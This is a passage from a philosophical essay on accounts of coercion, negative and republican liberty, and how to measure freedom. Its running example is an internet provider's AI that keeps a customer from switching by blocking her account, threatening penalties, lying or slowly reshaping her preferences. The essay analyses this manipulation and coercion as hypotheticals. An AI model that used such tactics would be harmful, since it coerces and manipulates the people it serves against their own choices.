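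A definition associated with Taking Children Seriously, an approach to upbringing that opposes coercion, depends only on what happens in one person's mind. According to Deutsch (2000), a person is coerced exactly when she acts on one want while a conflicting want is "active", meaning that a process of wanting is currently under way in the brain. Someone who buys an item for $10 would also like to keep the money, but this want is usually dormant. If she is regretting the purchase as she pays, she is in a state of coercion.

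Deutsch accepts that people who could have acted otherwise must have preferred what they did, so he does not define coercion as acting against a preference. However, his definition does not require a coercer. Ana would be under coercion if she switched freely while a wish to stay was still active, but not if she gave in to the penalty without a second thought. Hayek treats inner conflict as a separate subject. He says that a person who can't stick to her considered decisions because of passing emotion or weakness lacks "inner freedom," which he distinguishes from the freedom he cares about, freedom from coercion by other people.

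### Subjection to a foreign will

For Garnett, coercion means that another person's will has taken the place of one's own. He lists three ways to bring this about: physically moving or blocking someone, arranging her options so that she has no acceptable alternative, and arranging her preferences so that she wants to do as the other wishes. He analyses only the arranging of options in detail. In doing x, B has been subjected to A's will if three conditions hold:

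1. B does x because she believes that it is her only means of avoiding something worse than a certain threshold of badness.
2. A has acted successfully to get B to do x, either by helping to make that belief true or, if it is false, by helping to give it to her.
3. A is not moved solely by considerations that also effectively move B to do x.

Condition 2 separates threats from warnings. If someone truthfully tells a walker that a bridge is unsafe, and she takes another road, she has not been subjected to his will. She has been if he sabotaged the bridge to divert her or lied about it. Condition 3 excludes cases where the two people share a purpose. A man who gives a painkiller to someone in agony, so that she will take it and feel better, shares her goal. If he also wants to test a new drug on her and she does not share that aim, she is subject to his will with respect to the test.

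Whether the AI subjects Ana to its will in case 2 depends on the threshold. If anything below 5 is unacceptable to her, staying is her only acceptable option, and the AI has subjected her. If the threshold is 3.5, she could also give up her connection, which would leave her with an acceptable score of 4. Garnett leaves the exact threshold open, but he has in mind the conditions someone needs to have the life she has or has set out to have, and few internet contracts matter that much.

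The provider may still have done something wrong, because Garnett thinks the word "coercion" covers two concepts. One is a wrong, which he explains in terms of rights, broadly as Wertheimer does. The other is something bad for the person, who is serving another's purposes under pressure. A highwayman's victim suffers both. In Garnett's example of the wrong without the bad, a customs official illegally threatens to seize one of a rich traveller's many neckties unless he pays $100. The traveller pays because replacing the tie would cost $110. The official has wronged him, but the traveller could easily have refused, and his will remained his own. An unlawful penalty on Ana's contract is probably like this.

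A person can also suffer the bad without being wronged. Garnett's example is a destitute man who sells his kidney for $1,000 because he sees no other way to avoid starvation. If the buyer did not cause his poverty and owes him nothing, the buyer has violated no right, but the man still serves a stranger's purposes because he has no other choice. The distinction also helps explain justified coercion. A fair penalty for drunk driving wrongs nobody, but a driver who obeys only to avoid the penalty may still lose some freedom. Much of the disagreement over whether coercion is a moral concept seems less serious once we ask which of the two concepts each side means.

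Garnett's account also explains why it matters whether Ana gives in. Defiance may leave her worse off than giving in, but she still follows her own plan. He argues that there is a special good in standing firm against people who push us around, and that we could hardly understand liberation movements without recognizing this good.

Some consequences are harder to accept. Garnett says that the kidney seller would be just as coerced if the buyer paid him a million dollars, since he would still have no other choice, but it sounds odd to say that someone coerces a starving man by making him rich. Garnett replies that the subjection is a harm that accompanies the gains, and that a lower price adds exploitation, which is a different complaint. He also admits that a worker who receives two similar and acceptable job offers is subject to neither employer, because he can refuse either one. By the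 same reasoning, if every provider charged Ana much the same penalty on acceptable terms, no single provider would necessarily subject her to its will. Garnett suggests that a class of employers might have something like a will of its own, but explaining a market this way requires a large assumption.

Garnett's account also doesn't single out threats, and he doesn't intend it to. Lies can subject people to a foreign will, as the bridge example shows, and so can force and rearranging their preferences. Cases 1, 2, 4 and 5 are therefore still grouped together, as they were under the repaired definition, although the lie and the threat must now pass the threshold.

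### Responsibility for what the coercer does

Mitchell Berman's test for wrongful coercion holds that using a threat to make someone comply is wrong if carrying out the threat would be wrong, and permissible if carrying it out would be permissible. The test does not consider the victim's state of mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia observes, this seems to be an account of wrongful coercion only, and Berman apparently does not define coercion itself.

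Two of White's examples give the test good support. In the first, one boss threatens to fire an employee unless he hands in his reports by the end of the day, and another makes the same demand but threatens to slash his tires. The employee would rather lose his tires than his job, so he would find the threat to his tires easier to resist. Yet only the threat to his tires seems wrong, and neither the pressure on him nor the size of his loss can explain why. In the second, a private detective may refuse to investigate a theft unless the victim pays $1,000, but a police detective may not, because investigating is already her duty.

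It can be wrong to threaten an act that is itself permissible. A man may be free to burn the only copy of his own manuscript, but it is still wrong for him to threaten to burn it unless a woman goes out with him. Blackmail often involves this kind of threat. The reverse may also be possible, since some people think a state is permitted to threaten nuclear retaliation that it would be wrong to carry out.

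White agrees with Berman that there is a presumption against threatening to do something wrong but, unlike Berman, thinks the presumption can also apply when the threatened act would be permissible. He explains both claims by the way coercers shift responsibility onto their victims. Each of us is responsible for making sure that our own conduct is permissible. A mugger who says "your money or your life" announces that she won't do this herself and forces the task on her victim, who has to hand over his wallet to prevent the shooting.

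In Ana's case, the provider is responsible for not charging unlawful penalties, but its threat shifts that responsibility to Ana, who can prevent the penalties by staying. The man with the manuscript makes the woman responsible for protecting him from his own folly. The blackmailer should decide whether exposing an affair is worth the pain it will cause, but he makes exposure depend on whether his victim will pay. White thinks this explains why using the same threat to make the unfaithful spouse confess can be less objectionable. The person making that threat may still be judging conscientiously whether exposure is worth the pain.

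A warning also gives its recipient something to worry about, but the person who warns is not shirking a duty of his own. Shifting responsibility is also not always coercive. If someone tries to prove his loyalty to a friend by offering to commit any crime she names, he places on her a responsibility that should be his, but he does not make her do anything. In White's view, a coercer uses the shift of responsibility to override the victim's own reasons for acting otherwise.

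This account gives the best reply to the central difficulty. To Ana, the penalty is one more fact about her situation, and staying is a sensible response. But the provider cannot honestly describe the penalty that way, because it controls the penalty and ought not to impose it. If it tells her that switching simply carries a penalty of 7 and the choice is hers, it presents its own action as a fixed circumstance. The provider can therefore interfere with Ana's choice even when that choice is rational by her own goals.

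The weakness of White's account is that we must know who is responsible for what before we can apply it. A coach who makes late players run laps has not given up any responsibility, and her threat is not coercive in White's sense, because he reserves the word for threats that are presumptively wrong. If the provider is entitled to impose the penalty, its threat resembles the coach's. White explains why wrongful threats are wrong, but leaves it to other accounts to explain the technique that robbers and police officers share.

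### The coercer's intention and power

Grant Lamond thinks the threatener's intention is what makes a threat special. The threatener proposes to bring about a consequence because the other person does not want it, and commits himself to doing so if she refuses. Suppose one provider charges departing customers a fee of 7 to recover the price of a router, and another chooses the same fee because customers will hate paying it. Only the second deliberately sets back its customers' interests. Lamond does not have to decide what rights anyone has before saying that this needs a justification.

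However, not every intention to disadvantage someone seems to need a moral defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a person who arranges for a social rival to sit between two bores at dinner. This may be unkind, but it hardly needs defending, and threatening to do it would hardly be coercion. Scott Anderson adds in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* that a coercer need not be committed to carrying out the threat. A bluffer knows he won't, and a very powerful person may not have bothered to decide.

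Anderson thinks that most accounts since Nozick have paid too much attention to the victim's choice and too little to the coercer's power. He begins with a puzzle. Carrying out a threat after the victim has refused usually costs the threatener something and gains him nothing, apart from his reputation. A victim who knows this should refuse, and a threatener who knows that she knows it should not bother. Yet threats work. Anderson's explanation is that a coercer is usually much more powerful than his victim. If he can do her great harm at little cost, it would be foolish of her to bet on his being rational. (Ana's provider has an even easier time, since it collects the penalty as income.)

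His central case is the power to use force or violence. People need to avoid violence to achieve almost anything else, so someone who can inflict it can make them need to obey. A gunman therefore has to know very little about what his victim wants, whereas an AI that threatens a fee has to know, or guess, that this particular customer minds paying it.

Anderson's account differs most from the goal-based ones when the victim already wants to comply. Suppose Ana preferred her old provider from the start, with staying worth 10 and switching 6. A penalty for switching then leaves her no worse off by her own goals, because her best result is still 10. On the repaired definition, and on Nozick's conditions, the AI has not coerced her. On Anderson's account it may have, because coercion depends on whether the coercer uses coercive means with the aim of altering or constraining her choice. He points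 out that the criminal law constrains even people who would never break it. He also counts threats that fail, provided the power behind them is real.

This lets Anderson say that the robber and the police officer are doing the same kind of thing, whatever we think of their purposes. The account is less helpful in Ana's case, because Anderson only sketches how to extend it to economic power and social status, which he regards as probably the next most important bases for coercion after force. A fee of 7 might be an exercise of such power or merely a nuisance.

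### An AI without intentions

Suppose the provider's AI has no goal of keeping Ana. It tells her about the penalty because the text it learned from contains similar sentences in similar places, and a separate billing program will impose the charge. Ana believes the message and stays. Under accounts of coercion that focus on the person threatened, this can be treated much like any other threat. Accounts that depend on the coercer's purposes apply only if someone or something involved has those purposes.

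| Account | What the influencer must contribute | Could this AI satisfy it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hayek | Ends that the victim has to serve | Only if the provider's ends count |
| Frankfurt | A threat that arouses an irresistible desire | Yes |
| Feinberg | A credible threat and control of the options | Yes, if the billing program's control counts |
| Garnett | An act meant to make her comply, for purposes she does not share | No |
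| Berman | A proposal to do something wrong | Yes, if the charge is wrong whoever imposes it |
| White | A responsibility that it should bear and passes to her | No, though the provider could |
| Lamond | An intention to disadvantage her | No |
| Anderson | Power over her, used to constrain her choice | In part |

The repaired definition is one of the accounts that require a purpose, because the influencer must act in order to change what Ana does. Without that clause, an AI could satisfy the definition by accident, but so could the storm that brings down the rival's cables. Deutsch's definition doesn't require an influencer, so the AI's lack of intentions doesn't affect whether it applies.

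Garnett comes close to allowing for the unintended case. He describes a husband whose violent rages leave his wife no choice but to cater to his wishes, though he is too self-absorbed to notice. The husband does not subject her to his will, since he isn't trying to, but she is still subject to it. Garnett considers this a serious form of unfreedom but reserves "coercion" for the intentional kind. Even being subject to the husband's will in this weaker sense requires that the wife's behaviour be connected with something he desires. Ana therefore could not be subject to the will of an AI without desires, but she could be subject to the will of the company that deployed it.

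Anderson discusses a joke that the hearer takes for a real threat. The joker did not intend to coerce, but he had the power to carry out what he said, and Anderson compares him to someone careless with a loaded gun. The comparison also applies to a company that uses a text generator to answer customers and has a billing program that can charge them. If the generator outputs a made-up penalty for leaving and Ana stays a customer to avoid it, the company may have coerced her through recklessness, even though nobody there wanted to charge that penalty.

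The answers change if we ascribe goals to the AI in Dennett's sense, as a way of predicting what it does. An AI that reliably raises the penalty when customers hesitate, and drops the subject once they agree to stay, behaves as if it were trying to keep them. Garnett's conditions, and perhaps Lamond's, can then apply to it. White's account still requires an agent that is responsible for its conduct, and the AI does not become responsible just because ascribing goals to it helps us predict its behavior. If the company set the penalty and the AI only reports it, the company is making the threat, and the AI's message is closer to a third party's warning.

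## Freedom as the absence of constraints

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin (1959) assumes that to coerce a man is to deprive him of freedom, then asks, "freedom from what?" He distinguishes two answers. A person has negative liberty to the extent that other people do not interfere with what she does, and positive liberty to the extent that she controls her own life.

In *Negative and Positive Freedom*, Gerald MacCallum (1967) argued that every intelligible claim about an agent's freedom has the form "x is free from y to do or become z." Here x is the agent, y is whatever might prevent her, and z is an action or a condition. Everyday speech often leaves one of the three out. "Free beer" means that people are free from the usual rules of the market to drink the beer without paying. "Freedom from hunger" means that people are free from economic and political barriers to get enough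 to eat. It doesn't mean that nobody is hungry, because a hunger striker is hungry on purpose. On this view, "freedom from" and "freedom to" are parts of one claim, not two kinds of freedom. Skinner, in *A Third Concept of Liberty*, says that the now common belief that one formula covers all talk of freedom is largely due to MacCallum's article.

Theories of freedom fill the three places differently. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), a smoker drives to the tobacconist before it closes, knowing that she will probably miss a train to an appointment she cares about. If x is the whole woman with all her desires, and y is an external obstacle such as a roadblock, she is free to drive wherever she likes, because nothing blocks her way. If x is only her reflective self, her craving can count as an obstacle, and she is not free to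 keep her appointment. Some writers have extended x beyond one person, so that a nation's independence becomes part of each citizen's freedom. MacCallum argues that these writers disagree about what a person is and what can obstruct her, and that describing their dispute as one about the meaning of "freedom" hides this.

He also advises against asking whether someone is free without saying from what and to do what. In case 2, Ana is free from locks, but not from charges, when switching providers. The dispute about threats is over whether a charge is the right sort of thing to count as what someone is free or unfree from.

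The philosopher Charles Taylor described positive freedom as actually directing one's life, whereas the formula seems to cover only the chance to do so. Eric Nelson replied that having the chance and acting on it coincide if we count enough things as constraints. If nothing stops the smoker from going to her appointment, not even a contrary desire, then she goes.

### Natural and human, internal and external

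Suppose a storm brings down the rival's cables, so that Ana can't switch. Most theorists of negative liberty would say that she is unable to switch but not unfree to, because they think only other people can make someone unfree. They disagree about whether she is free to switch. Hillel Steiner holds that everyone is either free or unfree to do a given thing, so Ana remains free to switch even though she can't. Matthew Kramer, a legal philosopher, equates freedom with ability and unfreedom with prevention by others, so in his view she is neither free nor unfree to switch.

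Now suppose that a fault in the provider's software stops it from releasing Ana's account, although nobody wanted to keep her. Steiner and Kramer count her as unfree if another person's action caused the obstacle. Others, such as the political theorist David Miller, count her as unfree only if someone is morally responsible for it, so the answer may depend on how carefully the provider tested its software. A stricter view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Hayek among others, counts only obstacles that someone creates intentionally. On that view, neither the fault nor the storm makes Ana unfree.

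Amartya Sen and G. A. Cohen, by contrast, treat any inability as a lack of freedom. MacCallum gives the main reason for this. If we care about policies and the misery they can relieve, it matters whether people can remove an obstacle and what they would have to give up to do so, but it hardly matters whether people created it. The opposing argument is that freedom also concerns how people treat each other. A man who can't walk may still object to a law forbidding him to leave town, although the law takes away nothing he could have done.

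Obstacles also differ in type. They can be outside a person, like a locked door, or inside her, like a phobia. An internal obstacle can be innate, as some phobias may be, or have an external cause, such as brainwashing. An obstacle can also make an action impossible or only make it burdensome. Steiner counts obstacles from almost any human source, but only if they make an action physically impossible. He excludes burdens because something is a burden only to a person who minds it, and he does not want facts about freedom to depend on facts about desire.

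### The prisoner who stops wanting to leave

The simplest definition makes freedom depend on desire by saying that a person is free if nobody prevents her from doing what she wants. Berlin came to reject this definition because it implies that a prisoner who wants to leave his cell can become free by ceasing to want to leave, even though the door is still locked. The definition also implies that a contented slave is already free. Berlin compared gaining freedom by giving up desires to treating a wounded leg by cutting it off.

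Stoics and ascetics taught that people can free themselves by giving up their desires. Defenders of negative liberty usually avoid this conclusion by changing the definition of freedom, so that a person is free if nobody prevents her from doing whatever she *might* want to do. Under this definition, a locked door makes a prisoner less free even if he no longer wants to leave his cell.

This matters if someone else can change what a person wants. Suppose the provider's AI blocks Ana from switching, as in case 1, and then spends months in friendly conversation with her until she would rather stay, as in case 5. By the simple definition, the block made her unfree and the conversations made her free again, although her account is still locked. An AI instructed to leave people free to do what they want could comply either by unlocking the account or by changing what Ana wants, but only changing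 what she wants would also keep her as a customer.

Berlin's correction closes this loophole but opens another. In case 5 without the block, the AI changes what Ana wants, but she can still switch on the original terms and has lost no options. If her freedom does not depend on what she wants, then changing what she wants leaves her exactly as free as before.

### Is Ana less free under the threat?

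Thomas Hobbes defined liberty as the absence of external impediments to motion. Fear is not an external impediment, so he concluded that "Feare, and Liberty are consistent." On his view, people who obey the law because they fear punishment are at liberty to disobey it. Steiner agrees and holds that neither threats nor offers reduce anyone's liberty. In case 2, Ana can still switch. If she does, the penalty itself, rather than its announcement, will deprive her of whatever she could have done with the money.

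This view treats threats and offers alike and requires no knowledge of Ana's mind. But it is hard to reconcile with the usual belief that laws restrict freedom, since most laws don't physically prevent anyone from breaking them. On this view, the threats in a police state would not reduce the freedom of a person who obeyed every law out of fear.

J. P. Day, Ian Carter and Kramer reply in a way that keeps Hobbes's physical notion of an obstacle. They point out that someone can be free to do each of two things without being free to do both. Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, gives the example of a man who can visit either the park or the beach today, but lives too far from either to visit both. Similarly, a mugger who threatens to stab his victim leaves him free to keep his wallet, but not free to keep it and then do things that being stabbed would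 prevent. Carter therefore measures a person's overall freedom by the combinations of actions open to her.

Suppose Ana's penalty is a sum of money worth 7 to her, and the benefit in case 3 is a sum worth 5.

| Combination | Before any proposal | With the penalty | With the offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay and keep the 7 | open | open | open |
| Switch and keep the 7 | open | closed | open |
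| Stay and get the 5 | closed | closed | open |
| Switch and get the 5 | closed | closed | closed |

The penalty removes one combination and adds none. Even without it, Ana could have ended up with 3 by switching and throwing away the money. The offer adds one combination and removes none. Unlike Steiner, Carter and Kramer can therefore say that the threat in case 2 makes Ana less free and the offer in case 3 does not.

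The last row shows that this reply must compare a person's options after a proposal with those they would otherwise have had, much as the accounts of coercion needed a baseline. Kramer says that someone who receives a genuine threat can't combine the discouraged action with whatever the penalty would block. But Ana can't combine switching with spending the provider's 5 either. Looking only at what is impossible after each proposal therefore wouldn't distinguish the threat from the offer. The offer did not close that combination, because without it Ana wouldn't have had the 5 to spend.

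This baseline is simpler than theirs, however, because it does not depend on what Ana is entitled to or would prefer. A fair penalty closes the same combination as an unfair one. The age of the penalty does not matter either. If the provider has charged departing customers for years, today's reminder does not change Ana's freedom, but she has been less free all along than she would have been without the charge. Ordinary prices close combinations too. Cohen pointed out that if someone without money tries to carry a jacket out of a shop, the shopkeeper or the police will stop him. Anyone who finds it absurd that a price tag reduces freedom will want a moral definition, but Carter and Kramer can reply that they are describing freedom, and that whether a reduction is justified is a separate question.

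Their reply depends on the threat being real. If the provider would never have charged Ana, she could have switched and kept the 7, so no combination was closed to her.

### Coercion without prevention

Garnett uses cases like this to argue that there are two kinds of negative freedom, the absence of prevention and the absence of coercion. Few writers have explicitly distinguished the two. Berlin and Hayek both described freedom as the absence of coercion, while recent followers of Hobbes such as Steiner, Carter and Kramer analyse it as the absence of prevention alone. Garnett first distinguishes free persons from free actions. The mugger's victim is free to hand over his wallet, since nothing stops him, but he does not hand it over freely. The same distinction separates prevention from coercion, because a person cannot do what someone else has prevented her from doing, but does do what she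 is coerced into doing. In case 1 Ana is unfree to switch, and in case 2 she stays, but not freely.

Garnett thinks the freedom of persons, which prevention reduces, can't be separated from the freedom of actions, which coercion reduces. Someone who acts under coercion nearly all the time, as an enslaved person may, can't be a largely free person. Carter and Kramer's combinations usually explain how the two are connected, because a real threat also prevents something. But Garnett then describes two cases in which nothing is prevented.

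In the first case, A has implanted a chip in B's heart that will kill B at the press of a button, and uses it to make B do whatever A wants. After five years the chip breaks, but nobody notices, and B goes on obeying for another five years. During the second period, B could defy A without being harmed, so a theory based only on prevention implies that B is now free of A, even though B still obeys for fear of death.

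On Kramer's account, ignorance is an obstacle that reduces freedom in proportion to how hard it is to overcome. A prisoner who doesn't know the code to a lock is unfree to open it, though less so if the code is somewhere in the cell and he would probably find it. But B could find out about the chip at once by disobeying A. Kramer discusses a woman, Kathy, whose kidnapper has forgotten to lock the shed. She doesn't try the door because she wrongly believes it is locked. Kramer says that she is free to leave but does not use her freedom, and by the same reasoning, B is free to defy A.

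In the second case, the chip is in B's brain, and A can use it to change B's preference from x to y. Carter and Kramer both say that brainwashing can greatly reduce freedom, and Kramer's explanation is that whoever controls a person's mind keeps her from choosing otherwise. Garnett replies that they are not entitled to this explanation, because a preference for apples does not prevent anyone from choosing oranges. An extremely virtuous person may be almost certain never to steal, but he is still free to steal. Likewise, if the chip makes B 99 percent likely to choose y, B is still free to choose x. This is true even though another person caused the preference. A good argument from A could also have made B prefer y, and nobody thinks that a good argument prevents people from ignoring it.

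Garnett concludes that the chip differs from the argument because the chip subjects B to another's will. The negative theorist must therefore care about both blocked opportunities and subjection to other people, even though they usually go together. The software fault that locks Ana's account, by contrast, blocks an option without subjecting her to another's will, because nobody is using it to make her do anything.

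Garnett's argument against the prevention theorists is strong because it relies on their own view that freedom doesn't depend on desire. His positive account is less complete, and he admits that it is tricky to say what subjection to a foreign will is when it works through a person's preferences. Most people would call the second case manipulation, but Garnett doesn't think the choice of word matters much. If someone insists that coercion requires prevention, we will need another name for what happens to B.

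### Power that nobody uses

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that a person can be unfree even if nobody coerces her, prevents her from acting or interferes with her in any other way. For example, a slave is unfree even if her master is kind and never interferes. Pettit calls this condition domination, which he defines as being subject to someone's capacity to interfere on an arbitrary basis, at will and with impunity, and he defines freedom as the absence of domination. His view belongs to the republican tradition, which takes the slave as its model of an unfree person.

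Suppose the provider's terms allow it to lock any account whenever it likes, without giving a reason. It has never done this, and its AI is always helpful. On Pettit's view, Ana is still not free to switch. Conversely, if a regulator freezes accounts to stop fraud, under rules that force it to serve the customers' own declared interests, it interferes with Ana but does not dominate her.

Carter and Kramer object that an unused power removes no option, and they think they can already explain any loss of freedom it does cause. If Ana has to flatter the AI to keep her account open, she can't both switch and be rude to it. If the provider might lock her account, she has less freedom on average, in proportion to how likely that is. But if the provider would certainly never use the power and asks for nothing in return, they find no freedom that she has lost. One can also deny that such a power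 is ever unused. A master who would stop his slave from leaving is already keeping him there, just as a locked cell keeps a prisoner who never tries the door. But this argument applies only to masters who would in fact interfere.

Pettit's reply extends Berlin's argument about the prisoner. If Ana were free merely because the AI is well disposed towards her, she could make herself free by ingratiating herself with it. That seems as absurd as a prisoner becoming free by giving up the wish to leave. Ana would be adapting her behaviour to please the AI, much as the prisoner adapts his desires to the locked door. According to Pettit, she is free only if interference is impossible, not merely unlikely.

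Requiring that nobody be able to interfere is too strict. A stranger could always stab someone in the street, but that does not make every pedestrian unfree to walk there. Republicans therefore require only that nobody can interfere with impunity. It is then unclear how reliable the punishment must be, for example whether attackers still act with impunity if the police catch 70 percent of them. A large enough group acting together could also overpower almost anyone, which would mean that everyone is dominated. Frank Lovett and Pettit answer that a group dominates only if its members know of each other's intentions and have an obvious plan for acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia criticizes this answer as somewhat ad hoc and notes that many groups would still meet the conditions.

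Sean Ingham and Lovett have since proposed that a possible interference can be disregarded if little would change when everyone learned that the person is not inclined to interfere. In a society that lets husbands rule their wives, an employer who learned that one husband is benevolent might offer his wife a job, so his power matters. Where people already expect husbands not to interfere, the same news changes nothing. Critics reply that this proposal just restates the standard that interference be improbable. They also describe a husband who could stop his wife from leaving the house, though she is terminally ill and, as everyone knows, does not want to leave. News of his good will would change nothing, but he still has the power to keep her there.

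One provider has a contractual right to lock accounts, and there is a 1 percent chance that it will lock Ana's. Another has no such right, but there is a 1 percent chance that it will lock her account illegally and be held liable in court. If the locks are equally bad for her, she is equally free with both providers according to a theory based on probable constraints. Pettit would say that only the first provider dominates her, because it doesn't have to answer for locking her account. Most people would rather be the second provider's customer, but they may disagree about whether this is because Ana is freer there or because she has a legal remedy.

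### When the options are open but the deliberation is poor

Suppose a woman grew up in an isolated religious community that taught her very little about the outside world. She now has the money to leave. Nobody would stop her, and nobody has the power to. She stays because she wants to, but it has never seriously occurred to her that someone like her could live differently. By the standards of negative and republican freedom, she seems free to leave. On Pettit's account, her freedom depends on whether she has the means to take each option and whether anyone could arbitrarily interfere, not on how she arrived at her choice.

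One can argue that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A free person must also be able to weigh her options competently, and her preferences and values must have developed without undue influence. The same argument applies to people who use software. For example, Ana might be allowed to leave without charge every March, but under a clause on page 90 of a contract that hardly any customer could be expected to read. A ride-hailing company might give its drivers unpredictable bonuses and a weekly rank, so that a driver who had planned to go home keeps working past exhaustion. Neither company has removed the option or threatened to, but the first relies on the limits of people's attention and the second on their emotions. Other people can also make it harder to weigh options competently, for instance when a recommendation system fills someone's feed with frightening and false stories.

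The theories of constraint can deal with some of these cases. Kramer's treatment of ignorance applies to the hidden clause, since finding page 90 is much harder than trying a shed door. MacCallum's formula can also cover the woman in the religious community, because z can be something a person becomes as well as something she does. We can say that her upbringing left her unfree to become someone with other goals. The driver is harder to fit in because he knows that he can stop and, at the moment, wants to continue, so his case is close to the preference for apples.

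The philosopher John Christman defines positive freedom in terms of how people form their desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he would call a woman in a fundamentalist community unfree if indoctrination or deceit had produced her wish to conform, and free if she had rationally compared conforming with other options that were really available. Christman thinks this avoids the danger Berlin saw in positive liberty, that rulers would claim to know what people's "true" selves wanted and force them to do it in the name of freedom. If freedom depends on how a desire was formed and not on what it is for, forcing the woman to leave can't make her freer.

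Carter is still wary of assessing people's internal constraints. He holds that respecting people can mean taking their choices at face value, and that a liberal may have good reason to ignore internal constraints deliberately. Otherwise someone has to judge whether Ana's reasons for staying are good enough, and that person gains a power over her that Pettit would want to check. Christman's account at least limits what could follow from such a judgment, because a regulator could make Ana freer by requiring the provider to put the March clause on the first page, but not by cancelling her contract for her.

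## Measuring freedom by options or by goals

A regulator who wants to make Ana freer needs a way to measure her freedom. One measure is the number of options she has, and another is how good her best option is, judged by her goals. If the provider blocks the switch, the number of options falls from 3 to 2 and the value of her best option falls from 10 to 6. If the provider instead stops her from going without a connection, the number of options also falls to 2, but her best option is still worth 10.

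### From three axioms to counting

Economists call the set of options open to a person a menu or an opportunity set. Write A ≽ B for "menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B", A ≻ B for "more freedom" and A ~ B for "equal freedom". Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked what follows from three plausible axioms about this ranking:

1. Indifference between no-choice situations. Any two menus with a single option offer the same freedom: {x} ~ {y}.
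2. Monotonicity. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone: {x, y} ≻ {x}.
3. Independence. Adding the same new option to two menus does not change how they rank. If x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}.

Assume also that the ranking is transitive, so that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Then only one ranking is possible: A ≽ B if and only if A has at least as many options as B.

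Ana's options show why. By the first axiom, {stay} ~ {switch}. If we add going without a connection to both menus, then {stay, go without} ~ {switch, go without} by the third axiom. The same two steps work for a menu of any size, so we can always swap one option for another without changing the amount of freedom. A series of swaps turns any menu into any other menu of the same size, so by transitivity all menus of the same size offer equal freedom. If we add the same options to both sides of {x, y} ≻ {x}, the larger menu still offers more freedom, so an extra option always adds freedom. A menu of five therefore offers more freedom than any three of its own options, and so more than any other three, since all menus of three offer equal freedom.

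The result is hard to accept even for Ana's small menu, because it implies that she is equally free whether the provider blocks the option she likes best or the one she likes least. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle". Cote (2021) reports in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* that they later rejected the conditions that led to it.

Counting open options also leaves out why the others are closed. Steiner accounts for this by measuring freedom as F/(F + U), where F is the number of actions that nobody prevents a person from doing and U is the number that someone does prevent. Ana's freedom starts at 3/3, or 1, and falls to 2/3 if the provider blocks the switch, but it stays at 1 if a storm brings down the rival's cables. Cote objects that many other formulas fit Steiner's reasons equally well. Kramer, for example, squares the numerator. If only the actions Ana is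 able to do count as free, his formula gives 3 at the start, 2 after the storm and 4/3 after the block. But on Steiner's formula, two people whom nobody prevents from doing anything are equally free, even if one of them can do far more.

### Three terrible options

Amartya Sen's best-known objection is that counting options ignores preferences. If one town has three internet providers with terrible contracts and another has three with fine contracts, counting implies that residents of both towns are equally free. Sen thinks three terrible options are not as good as three fine ones, so he rejects the first two axioms. If someone has only one option, it matters whether she would have chosen it, and adding an option that nobody would want does not obviously make her freer.

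Cote defends the first axiom and considers it about as certain as anything in the theory of freedom, since two people who each have no choice at all are equally unfree. On his view, the quality of the options affects how valuable a person's freedom is, but not how much of it she has. Residents of the two towns would then be equally free, but freedom would be worth more in the second. A regulator who wanted to help the first town would still need a way to measure the quality of the options.

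Economists usually measure the quality of a menu by the value of its best option. Gekker and Piggins (2009), in *Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse*, point out a problem with using this to measure freedom. For someone who prefers steak to everything else, a menu with only steak ranks above a menu of monkfish, lamb, risotto and salad, although it gives her no choice about what to eat. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, whose favourite occupation is civil engineering. By this measure, she has the same opportunities whether she chooses engineering from a wide range of careers or it is the only career open to her.

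Combining the number of options with their quality can produce rankings that are not transitive. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* examines Sen's suggestion that preferences should supplement freedom of choice. The combined ranking is sure to be transitive only if the person's preferences already favour whatever offers more freedom.

The third axiom has a problem with near-duplicate options. *Defining Freedom*, an online essay, observes that choosing whether to go to a ball is a freer choice than choosing whether to wear white or black socks to it. Suppose the provider offers Ana her present contract with a blue invoice. Adding this option to {stay} gives her two versions of the same contract, while adding it to {switch} gives her a real choice between providers. The third axiom implies that these two menus offer equal freedom, so a provider could make up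 for blocking the switch by adding another invoice colour.

It is hard to measure how varied a set of options is. One natural rule is that, when comparing two additions to a menu, the one that differs more from the most similar option already there adds more freedom. Martin van Hees proved that if there are at least four options in all, no transitive ranking can follow this rule in every case.

Pattanaik and Xu later took into account the preferences a reasonable person might have. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2004) describes two of the resulting rules. The first counts only the options in a menu that some reasonable person would like best, so pointless additions don't raise the count. It does not answer Sen's objection, because different reasonable people might each have a different favourite among three terrible contracts. The second rule also excludes an option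 if every reasonable person would find something better in the other menu, so none of the three terrible contracts counts when compared with the three fine ones. Both rules require someone to decide which preferences are reasonable.

### Keeping options for goals one may come to have

If Ana knew that her scores would never change, it would be hard to explain why she should care about options she will not take. In 1979 the economist David Kreps explained why she might care if she does not know what she will want later. Foster gives the example of Jill, who is unsure whether she prefers teaching or engineering, so both options are valuable to her now, although she will take only one.

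In one version, the economist Kenneth Arrow assigns a probability to each set of goals that a person may come to have. The value of a menu is the average of the best score it allows under each set of goals, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose Ana is equally likely next year to still have her present goals or to want to spend her evenings offline. If she wants her evenings offline, staying scores 5, switching 2 and going without a connection 9.

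| Menu | Best by present goals | Best by offline goals | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three options | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Without switching | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Without going offline | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Without staying | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |

Ana would not go offline today, but keeping that option is worth 2 points to her, the same as keeping the option to switch. The option to stay adds nothing because it is not the best option by either set of goals.

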